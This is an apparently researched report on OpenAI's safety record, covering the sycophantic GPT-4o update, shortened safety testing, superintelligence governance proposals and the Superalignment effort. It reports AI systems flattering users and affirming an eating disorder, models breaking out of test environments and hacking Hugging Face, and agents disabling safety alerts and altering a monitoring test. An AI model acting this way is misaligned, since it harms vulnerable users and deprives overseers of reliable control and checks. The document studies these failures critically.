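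ChatGPT therefore very probably brought other companies' products to market sooner. It is less certain whether it also sped up the underlying research, since Alexander noted that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's earlier ones. He guessed that people at OpenAI hoped to build a lead over less careful developers and use it to work on safety when AI became dangerous, but they won't have that lead if rivals catch up within months. He added that the plan works only if companies that race now act responsibly later, when they would have more to lose by slowing down.

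Soares suspected that the whole argument was a rationalisation for continuing to do exciting work. He later wrote that Altman had changed some phrasing in response to his comments but hadn't engaged with the arguments enough to shift his own views on the main disagreements. *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023) is the closest thing to a public reply from OpenAI. In it, the company cited its long wait before releasing GPT-4 and wrote that global governance was needed "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". The company thus acknowledged the danger of a race and assigned much of the solution to governments.

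### What real use has taught OpenAI

OpenAI's strongest argument for releasing its systems step by step is that it learns from how people use them. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), by OpenAI's Miles Brundage and colleagues, describes two years of running GPT-3 and related models through the API. The company had prepared for political disinformation, but the hundreds of people it stopped from misusing GPT-3 were doing a much wider range of things, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited the length of the model's answers because it feared long misleading articles, but a pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on violations. A laboratory test probably could not have revealed what strangers would choose to do. However, these are OpenAI's own observations, and it published no rates that outsiders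 could check.

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is a more revealing case. OpenAI updated the model's personality from time to time, and this update made it sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more high-scoring ones. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

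The model then did well on the company's standard test sets, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Safety tests covered mainly malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the users' approval, and it decided to launch the update.

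The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by *Bloomberg*, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

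This shows how quickly a company can correct a model that it hosts. But OpenAI's testers had already noticed something, so the fault could have been found without real use. Learning from users had also helped cause the fault, since people tend to reward agreeable answers. The rollout took only two days, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With a slower rollout, OpenAI would have learned the same lesson while exposing fewer people to the fault.

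Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It also committed to blocking launches based on testers' impressions, even when user trials look good. Outsiders would struggle to verify that commitment, because the public may never learn of a launch that OpenAI blocks.

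### Failures that deployment cannot teach

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update because the harm was visible within days and the old model was still available. Some failures can't be reversed this way. For example, if someone used a model to create and release a pathogen, withdrawing the model would not contain the pathogen.

OpenAI said it aimed to reduce the number of situations in which developers have only one chance to get things right. Soares replied that continually deploying weak systems doesn't remove those situations. They disagree about whether strong systems will fail in the same ways as weak ones. If they do, each release helps developers prepare for the next. If a system becomes dangerous only once it can evade its developers, its weaker predecessors can't fail in that way, and developers may have only one chance to deal with it. Soares recommended studying how existing models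 work internally, which needs no public release. Developers can do this research while also deploying models, but only deployment brings in revenue.

OpenAI has partly accepted the limits of iterative deployment, and proposed to assess the gravest dangers before release. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described combining iterative deployment with its Preparedness Framework, a set of in-house rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Under the rules at the time, it would test models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and would not deploy a model rated "High" or "Critical" unless safeguards brought the risk down to "Medium".

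Gradual public release does not protect against harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it. In a talk reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an OpenAI engineer acknowledged that the company's models broke out of their test environment in 2026, and that staff learned of a second breakout only after Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that unknown models had hacked it.

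### Has OpenAI grown more cautious?

Testing before release matters more if deployment can't teach developers about the worst failures. In February 2023 OpenAI wrote that it was becoming "increasingly cautious" as its systems approached AGI, and in April it promised to continue doing so. It reported that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, and said later models might sometimes need longer. The timing is plausible, since GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and came out the following March.

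Journalists have since reported much shorter periods. The *Washington Post* reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that testers compressed GPT-4o's evaluations under the Preparedness Framework into a single week before its launch in May 2024. Three people told the *Post* that safety staff felt pressure to meet management's launch date, and one said "We basically failed at the process", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI had invited employees to the launch party before the tests began. In the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, a member of OpenAI's preparedness team also conceded that the schedule had been tight and said the company was rethinking its approach.

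The rethinking apparently didn't lead to longer tests. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that testers had only days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* explained that one of the models was o3 and that the sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

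The six months for GPT-4 included work to improve the model, while the week for GPT-4o covered one set of tests, so the figures aren't quite comparable. Employees also expected GPT-4o to pass, and a company can reasonably spend less time on a model that resembles one it already understands. Automation can also shorten some tests.

In 2025, Windows Central cited a person familiar with GPT-4's testing who said that testers found some of the model's dangerous capabilities only after two months. A review lasting days could easily miss something that took that long to find in an older model. Testing time alone can't show whether OpenAI kept its general promise, because caution can take other forms, such as stronger safeguards or a narrower release. But on testing time, the reports from 2024 and 2025 indicate that OpenAI did the opposite of what it had led people to expect.

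## What would an international agency for superintelligence do?

In May 2023, two months after GPT-4 came out, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for the most advanced AI projects. The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the proposal, labs would eventually lose some of their freedom to decide how long to test their own models. A lab with that freedom can shorten the tests when a competitor gets close.

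### The 2023 proposal

The new authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability, or of a resource such as compute. An official can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run, but can test a system's capability only once some version of it exists. OpenAI's proposal gives no figure for either threshold. The European Union later set a compute threshold in its AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

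Above the threshold, the agency could inspect systems, require audits, test systems against safety standards and restrict how widely a developer deployed them. It might, for example, let a lab use a new system for its own research but forbid a public release until an audit was done. It could also set levels of security, presumably including how well a lab must protect its models from theft. Under the proposal, the agency would concentrate on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

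"Governance of superintelligence" proposed letting companies and open-source projects develop models below "a significant capability threshold" without this regulation, including licences and audits, which it called burdensome. OpenAI thought the risks of existing systems were similar to those of other internet technologies. The exemption would protect small developers, but in May 2023 it would also have covered everything OpenAI sold.

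OpenAI described three stages. Companies could first voluntarily adopt some of what the agency might one day require. Individual countries could then implement those requirements, and the international authority would come last. OpenAI set no dates and did not say what should prompt the move from one stage to the next.

Besides the agency, OpenAI wanted the leading developers to coordinate. It suggested that major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or that developers could agree, with the agency's backing, to limit how fast capability grows each year. A joint project would end the race among its members and leave fewer sites to inspect. But it would also put the world's most powerful technology under one management, and OpenAI did not say who should run it.

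OpenAI preferred oversight to a halt. It argued that the benefits of superintelligence are so great, and so many groups are trying to build it at ever lower cost, that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. But an authority that inspects every project above a threshold must also find the projects that hide from it, so it would have to watch the same chips and data centres as an authority enforcing a ban. Inspection would still reduce the need for surveillance somewhat, because developers who submit to it can keep working and selling, and so have less reason to hide.

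### How the IAEA works

The IAEA was founded in 1957 and carries out inspections under treaties. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. Each country declares what it holds and where. Inspectors check operators' records against their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", which is roughly enough to make a bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium).

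A system built around declarations can miss what a country doesn't declare. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot close a nuclear plant or fine its owner. If a country breaks its agreement with the IAEA, the agency's 35-member Board of Governors can report it to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The board reported North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2006. The Security Council later imposed sanctions on both, but North Korea had already announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA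 also publishes safety standards for reactors, which countries may choose to adopt into law.

OpenAI's proposed authority would be considerably stronger than its model, the IAEA. The IAEA inspects and reports, but it has no general power to stop a country from using a reactor or to dictate how well the country must guard it.

### Testing the comparison

"Governance of superintelligence" cites the tracking of compute and energy as a reason to hope that such an agency could work. The comparison with the IAEA is strongest here, because few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and a data centre large enough to train a frontier model uses too much electricity to hide easily. An authority could register chips at the factory and count them later, much as the IAEA counts fuel assemblies.

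But inspectors can't tell from a count whether the chips are serving customers or training a more dangerous model. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model held in their memory, and the developer would keep records of the training run. Inspectors could then check whether the recorded run would have produced those snapshots. Officials would also have to track chips through the supply chain, because a developer with a large untracked stock could avoid the checks.

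Model weights are harder to fit into the comparison with nuclear material. An inspector can detect a theft of plutonium by measuring what remains, but someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not show the theft. Running a stolen model also takes far fewer chips than training it did, so an agency that watches only large data centres might never find the thief. It would have to prevent the theft, which makes the power to set security levels one of the most important in the 2023 proposal.

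An AI agency would also have to keep revising its compute threshold. The IAEA has used the same 8-kilogram figure for decades, but AI developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take an eighth of that in two years and a sixty-fourth in four. An agency that left its threshold alone would miss increasingly capable systems, while one that kept lowering it would eventually be inspecting the small developers that OpenAI wanted to exempt.

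A capability threshold avoids this problem if someone can measure capability reliably. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations. In November 2026, however, it conceded that interpreting the standards would require some judgment and that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

Unlike uranium, AI systems can interfere with the monitoring itself. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese news analysis, described two cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. In the first, GPT-6.1 Sol was helping a researcher repair an evaluation process. It had been instructed not to send Slack messages, but it applied the instruction too broadly and switched off automatic safety alerts. Three days later, GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring connection while editing a program and changed the test that checked for it. OpenAI had no satisfactory explanation, and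 the cases don't prove that either model was trying to escape oversight. But inspectors who relied on a lab's records would need some assurance that the lab's AI had not altered them.

The largest difference may be political. The nuclear treaty requires full inspection of countries that lack nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers it recognises, including the United States and China, accept inspections only at sites they offer. An AI agency would have to start by inspecting the leading AI countries, because superintelligence would most likely appear there. The two leaders, the United States and China, could also veto any response by the Security Council. The nuclear treaty promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, but the 2023 proposal does not say what a country would gain by admitting inspectors.

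### The standards paper of September 2026

By late 2025, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on common standards. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it suggested that frontier labs agree on shared safety principles, and compared this to the development of building codes and fire standards. The comparison makes an agreement among labs sound stronger than it would be, since builders follow codes largely because governments enforce them. In May 2026, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed a global governance body that would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy, none of which requires inspecting labs.

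OpenAI gave more detail on 21 September 2026 in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which called on the United States to lead the work. The first of the paper's two proposed mechanisms would help countries develop national and international standards that complement each other. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that it would build on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models, in ten countries including Britain, Japan, India and Kenya. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would have a central role alongside national industry bodies.

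The second mechanism is a set of common measurements and rules for reporting incidents. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, OpenAI argued that countries can't easily compare risks while they define incidents and evaluate models differently. Under common rules, for instance, Japan and the United States would use the same scale to rate the severity of a model breaking out of a test environment. *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* (Curi, 2026) reported that an OpenAI official told Axios the standards should cover incidents in testing as well as in the real world. OpenAI also wanted to measure how much research AI systems do on their own inside a company, and to specify which automated research should trigger immediate human review.

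These ideas would make an inspector's work easier, but the paper doesn't propose an inspector with the powers of the agency OpenAI proposed in 2023. Constantin quoted OpenAI as saying the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". National governments would decide whether to write them into law. OpenAI compared this to aviation, where countries share technical standards but keep their own authority. But a country can also restrict foreign airlines whose home governments fail to enforce those standards. A similar rule for AI would give the standards more force.

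The paper may be consistent with the 2023 proposal, which exempted less capable systems from licences and audits. OpenAI may regard today's most capable systems as still below the threshold for those requirements. But the paper's standards are meant to address recursive self-improvement, a likely route to superintelligence, and OpenAI has not explained when the 2023 proposal's stronger system should replace this lighter one.

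Membership is another open question. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considered three groupings: the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety; the United States and China, possibly with other signatories; and a globally inclusive group. OpenAI's list is closest to the first because it leaves out China. This should make agreement easier, but it would leave one of the two leading AI powers outside the system.

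### Altman at the Security Council

Two days after the paper appeared, Altman presented its proposals to the UN Security Council. He said that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*. ITHome's *OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲* reported that he applied this even to an estimate of 0.1%. He asked for standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance, and for reporting fast enough that the world could learn from failures before they became disasters. As in the paper, governments would be free to decide how to adopt the standards, which makes the proposal modest given his position on risk.

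The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quoted Altman's reminder that rival countries had come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology". But President Donald Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. At the Council, his science adviser Michael Kratsios urged governments to build their own expertise and limit cooperation mainly to sharing best practices, Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported. France called for an international regulatory framework, and China for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation.

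OpenAI's paper was therefore closer than its 2023 proposal to what the American government might accept. This may explain why the paper took a lighter approach, although OpenAI also had a commercial reason to avoid licences.

### Three routes to control

In October 2026, Altman reportedly returned to the stronger idea at an OpenAI staff meeting, where he described three ways the world might govern superintelligence and said OpenAI needed to decide within a year which one to pursue. This account comes from Huxiu's summary of a 19 October report by the technology publication The Information, which relied on two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting.

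Altman favoured an international regulator like the IAEA. He called the second route the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had once suggested an AI equivalent of CERN, the jointly funded European physics laboratory. In Altman's version, the main labs would merge or do their frontier research through a single institution, which would supply models to the participating countries. This resembles the joint project of 2023, but it also gives countries a reason to join. However, as Huxiu pointed out, the struggle for power would continue inside the institution after a merger.

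In the third route, the "Eliezer plan", one company develops AI that can improve itself and becomes rich enough to deny its rivals the chips they need. Altman described this as melting "everyone else's GPUs", the processors used for most AI work. The News' *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* quotes him as saying, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." The name refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety theorist who wrote in 2022 about burning all GPUs to show how drastic an action would have to be to prevent dangerous superintelligence. He explained that he wasn't recommending it.

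Altman also told staff that OpenAI could not risk falling behind while it waited for others to agree, which gives his preference less weight. Rivals and governments would have to coordinate to bring about a regulator or a merger, while one company could become dominant without anyone's agreement. If every lab keeps racing until a deal is ready, the outcome Altman called terrible remains possible, though close competition among several labs makes it less likely.

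### The labs' own standards body

While governments disagreed, the labs began work on an institution of their own. Hassabis had proposed a standards body for frontier AI in July 2026. According to Huxiu, companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and this could later become mandatory. Testers reportedly needed twice the 30-day maximum to find some of GPT-4's dangers.

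On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) said its model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers and investment firms. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, as Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. They then decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

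The body would help independent evaluators work inside AI companies and examine their safety practices, and it would help set up incident reporting. Huxiu reported that by October the companies were still arguing over whether the body should test models itself or leave testing to others. Outsiders might suspect it of favouring its founders if it both wrote and applied the tests. Independent organisations would need money, compute and access to unreleased models to do the testing.

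The FINRA comparison has a similar weakness to the IAEA one. FINRA is a private organisation, but American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and approves its rules. A firm that FINRA expels loses much of its business. Without a comparable law, an AI company could leave a standards body if it disliked a decision.

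### Which stage has the world reached?

The first stage, voluntary action by companies, is under way but incomplete. OpenAI has its own safety frameworks, and *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes its work through the Appia Foundation to make safety practices compatible across organisations and countries. The joint standards body would take this stage further if it opened and gained real access to unreleased models.

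The second stage has begun before the first is finished. The EU has binding rules, and *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) listed California, New York and Illinois as states that had advanced frontier safety legislation. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, presented these laws as groundwork for a global framework led by the United States. In September, he also called for mandatory national requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

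The third stage has not started. No international authority can inspect a frontier lab or restrict a release, and the American government opposes creating one. The closest development is that the United States and China were discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, The Korea Times reported before the two presidents met in September. Under such a system, each government would learn only what the other chose to disclose.

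## What was the four-year superalignment goal, and what replaced it?

On 5 July 2023, six weeks after proposing an international agency, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike. Even a powerful agency could only hold back an unsafe superintelligence, and making one safe is a research problem. The team's goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years, by July 2027.

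### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI's superalignment goal addressed a weakness in its main training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF rewards a model for the kind of answer that people prefer, so it works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. OpenAI wrote that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves, so its existing methods would not scale to superintelligence, which it thought could arrive within the decade.

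The team wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of compute to do some of the research. That researcher could help align a more capable system, which could help align the next, so people would have to align only the first one without such help. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the host described this first researcher as "trustworthy" as well as human-level, and making it trustworthy is most of the difficulty.

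OpenAI planned to align the first researcher in three steps:

1. Train it with a method that still works when people can't judge the results. Under "scalable oversight", other AI systems help people evaluate its work, for example by pointing out errors in a long program. The team also wanted to understand generalisation, meaning how a model applies what it learned from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.
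2. Validate it by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Stress-test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the team's techniques catch the worst of them. OpenAI called this adversarial testing.

In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved, which is a demanding standard that outsiders can apply. OpenAI also admitted that it might not achieve its four-year goal, and hoped that in that case its findings would at least help others plan.

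### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI's pledge of computing power was firmer, covering 20% of the compute the company had "secured to date". That wording fixes the amount at the July 2023 level, so the pledge becomes a smaller share of the total whenever OpenAI acquires more chips.

Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023 and kept 20 of them on superintelligence alignment throughout. If its total compute grows by a factor of *g* every year, alignment's share of the total after *t* years is 20% divided by *gᵗ*. The growth rates below are illustrative, not OpenAI's own figures.

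| Date | Total if compute doubles yearly | Share for alignment | Total if compute triples yearly | Share for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 | 20% | 100 | 20% |
| July 2024 | 200 | 10% | 300 | 6.7% |
| July 2025 | 400 | 5% | 900 | 2.2% |
| July 2026 | 800 | 2.5% | 2,700 | 0.7% |
| July 2027 | 1,600 | 1.25% | 8,100 | 0.2% |

If OpenAI meant to spread the 20 units over the four years, at 5 a year, the team would start with 5%, and every later share would also be a quarter of the one shown. But the compute OpenAI had "secured" may have included chips it had ordered but not yet received, which would make the starting total larger.

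The pledge could still have been generous in absolute terms, since a fifth of a leading lab's chips is far more than most academic researchers can use. But it did not entitle alignment researchers to a share of the computing capacity OpenAI added later, as a reader who remembers only "20%" might assume. By October 2025, OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*.

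### Weak models teaching strong ones

The team's main experiment addressed generalisation. Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a superhuman model, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) used a weak model in place of the people and a stronger one in place of the superhuman model. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest.

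For each task they measured three things. They first trained a small model on correct answers and recorded its accuracy, the "weak performance". They then had this model label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a large model on those labels, which gave the "weak-to-strong performance". Finally, they trained the same large model on correct answers to find its "strong ceiling". The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three:

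PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) ÷ (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small model scores 60%, the large model scores 90% when trained on correct answers, and the large model scores 75% when trained on the small model's labels, the PGR is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than the small model, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it did when trained on correct answers.

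It isn't obvious that the PGR should ever exceed 0, since the large model's training rewards it for copying the small one. The team's hypothesis was that a large model already knows a good deal about the task from its earlier training, so weak labels only have to show it which task to do. The results varied greatly:

| Task | PGR with plain training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions, such as ethics and common sense | Above 20% even with very weak teachers; often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, which raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
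| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers; above 40% for some small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the text of the conversations, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The plain method did worst on the preference task, which matters most here because RLHF depends on a model that predicts people's preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They called their improvements proofs of concept, and none worked consistently on all three tasks.

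They also found that large models picked up their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between student and teacher was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the training data. Stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference task and 15 on the language questions. But the researchers could identify the peak only by checking the correct answers, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability.

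Two differences from the real problem may have made the results too optimistic. Future models will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so human errors may be easier for them to copy than a small model's errors were for these models. The test questions also resembled material that people had already discussed online, and knowledge that no one has written down may be harder to draw out. In addition, the student models had no goals that conflicted with their teachers' labels. The experiment therefore tested how accurately such a model learns from an error-prone teacher, a narrower question than whether weak supervisors can control a strong system.

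Later theory supports the warning about copying. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the strong student model's errors and traces the main limits to the weak teacher and the training objective. The teacher must be accurate and well calibrated (its confidence must match how often it is right), and the student must not train on its labels for too long. For tasks with numerical answers, the paper proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. This result fits the success of the confidence method, which encouraged students to disagree with their teachers. It is less reassuring about superintelligence, because the teachers would then be people, whose accuracy on superhuman tasks is in doubt.

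### How the team ended

The team lasted less than eleven months. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said he had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. According to The Decoder, he also called building machines smarter than people "an inherently dangerous endeavor". OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other groups.

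Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI set each team's compute budget quarterly and let researchers request extra "flex" capacity between budgets. Company leaders routinely refused Superalignment's requests, although the team was already far below the promised 20%. Five sources said the problem got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever took part. Another said it had existed from the start. If that source is right, Sutskever's loss of influence can't fully explain the shortage.

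Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that safety work needed "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They emphasized models then in development, whereas Superalignment had worked on methods for models that did not yet exist. OpenAI could learn from testing its current models, but the July 2023 plan was based on the concern that methods that worked on those models would fail on much smarter ones.

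In July 2024 five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the 20% pledge. In their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, they asked what steps OpenAI was taking to do so or, if it would not, what percentage of its computing resources it was devoting to safety. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that OpenAI would continue to uphold the promise, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Altman wrote on X that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", according to NDTV.

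This defence is partly sound, because OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so the pledge never covered only the Superalignment team. But OpenAI had promised the compute for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and had described the safety of products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. If it counts all safety work towards the 20%, it can meet the target without doing what it promised. Altman's version also leaves out "secured to date", so read literally, it commits OpenAI to a fifth of its current compute, a much larger amount.

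The evidence that OpenAI underfunded Superalignment is fairly strong, although Kahn's sources were anonymous. Outsiders can't yet test whether the company as a whole spent the promised compute on aligning superintelligence, because the four years run until July 2027 and they have no breakdown of the spending.

### Other teams that closed

OpenAI broke up two more teams with related names. In October 2024 Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI would disperse the AGI Readiness team. The Mission Alignment team, created in September 2024, lasted until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*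 (Panda, 2026) covered the change that February. Despite having "alignment" in its name, the team promoted OpenAI's mission, so its closure is poor evidence about technical alignment research.

Aleksander Madry, who once led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks, left in May 2026 and returned in October to work with Pachocki. In his announcement, he wrote that AI progress had entered a different regime in which safety had to become a central priority, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Also in October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* calling the company's culture broken.

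The amount of work is a better measure than the number of teams. OpenAI reported that the workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. Growth picked up after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The figure is self-reported and measures labour rather than compute.

### From alignment researcher to AI researcher

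Along with the March 2028 target for an autonomous AI researcher, Altman and Pachocki set a goal of building an AI system with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026. The new targets kept the central idea of Superalignment, that OpenAI should build an artificial researcher, but expanded the researcher's work from alignment, as planned in 2023, to AI in general, which includes making models more capable. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher".

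OpenAI had promised to try to solve the alignment problem by July 2027, but its March 2028 date is for completing a tool. Its later plans give no date for solving alignment, so the four-year goal is best considered dropped, even though July 2027 has not yet arrived.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research, including work that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of agent labour for every human workday. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this more than three days of "research output", but OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran, not what they produced.

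The success rates are more informative. OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gives estimates of how often agents finished a task without help:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

A month after OpenAI declared the goal met, its agents failed to finish about two-thirds of the four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own. This doesn't contradict the claim, because an intern works under direction, and OpenAI had already disclosed that someone had to step in on over half of the successful tasks of this length. But the definition includes no success rate, so OpenAI could have declared the goal met at almost any level of performance. OpenAI also wrote the definition and judged for itself whether it had met it, and for the September figures it used an AI system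 to judge whether tasks had succeeded.

OpenAI also cautioned that some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Agents succeeded alone at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* listed research judgment and experiment planning among the remaining weaknesses, and said that work that looks finished can need substantial correction.

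For the 2028 goal, the source of new ideas matters more than the number of finished tasks. When OpenAI asked its staff about GPT-6 Astra, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. In this small sample, AI has begun to contribute ideas for making models more capable, but not yet for monitoring them.

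### "An Alien Mind"

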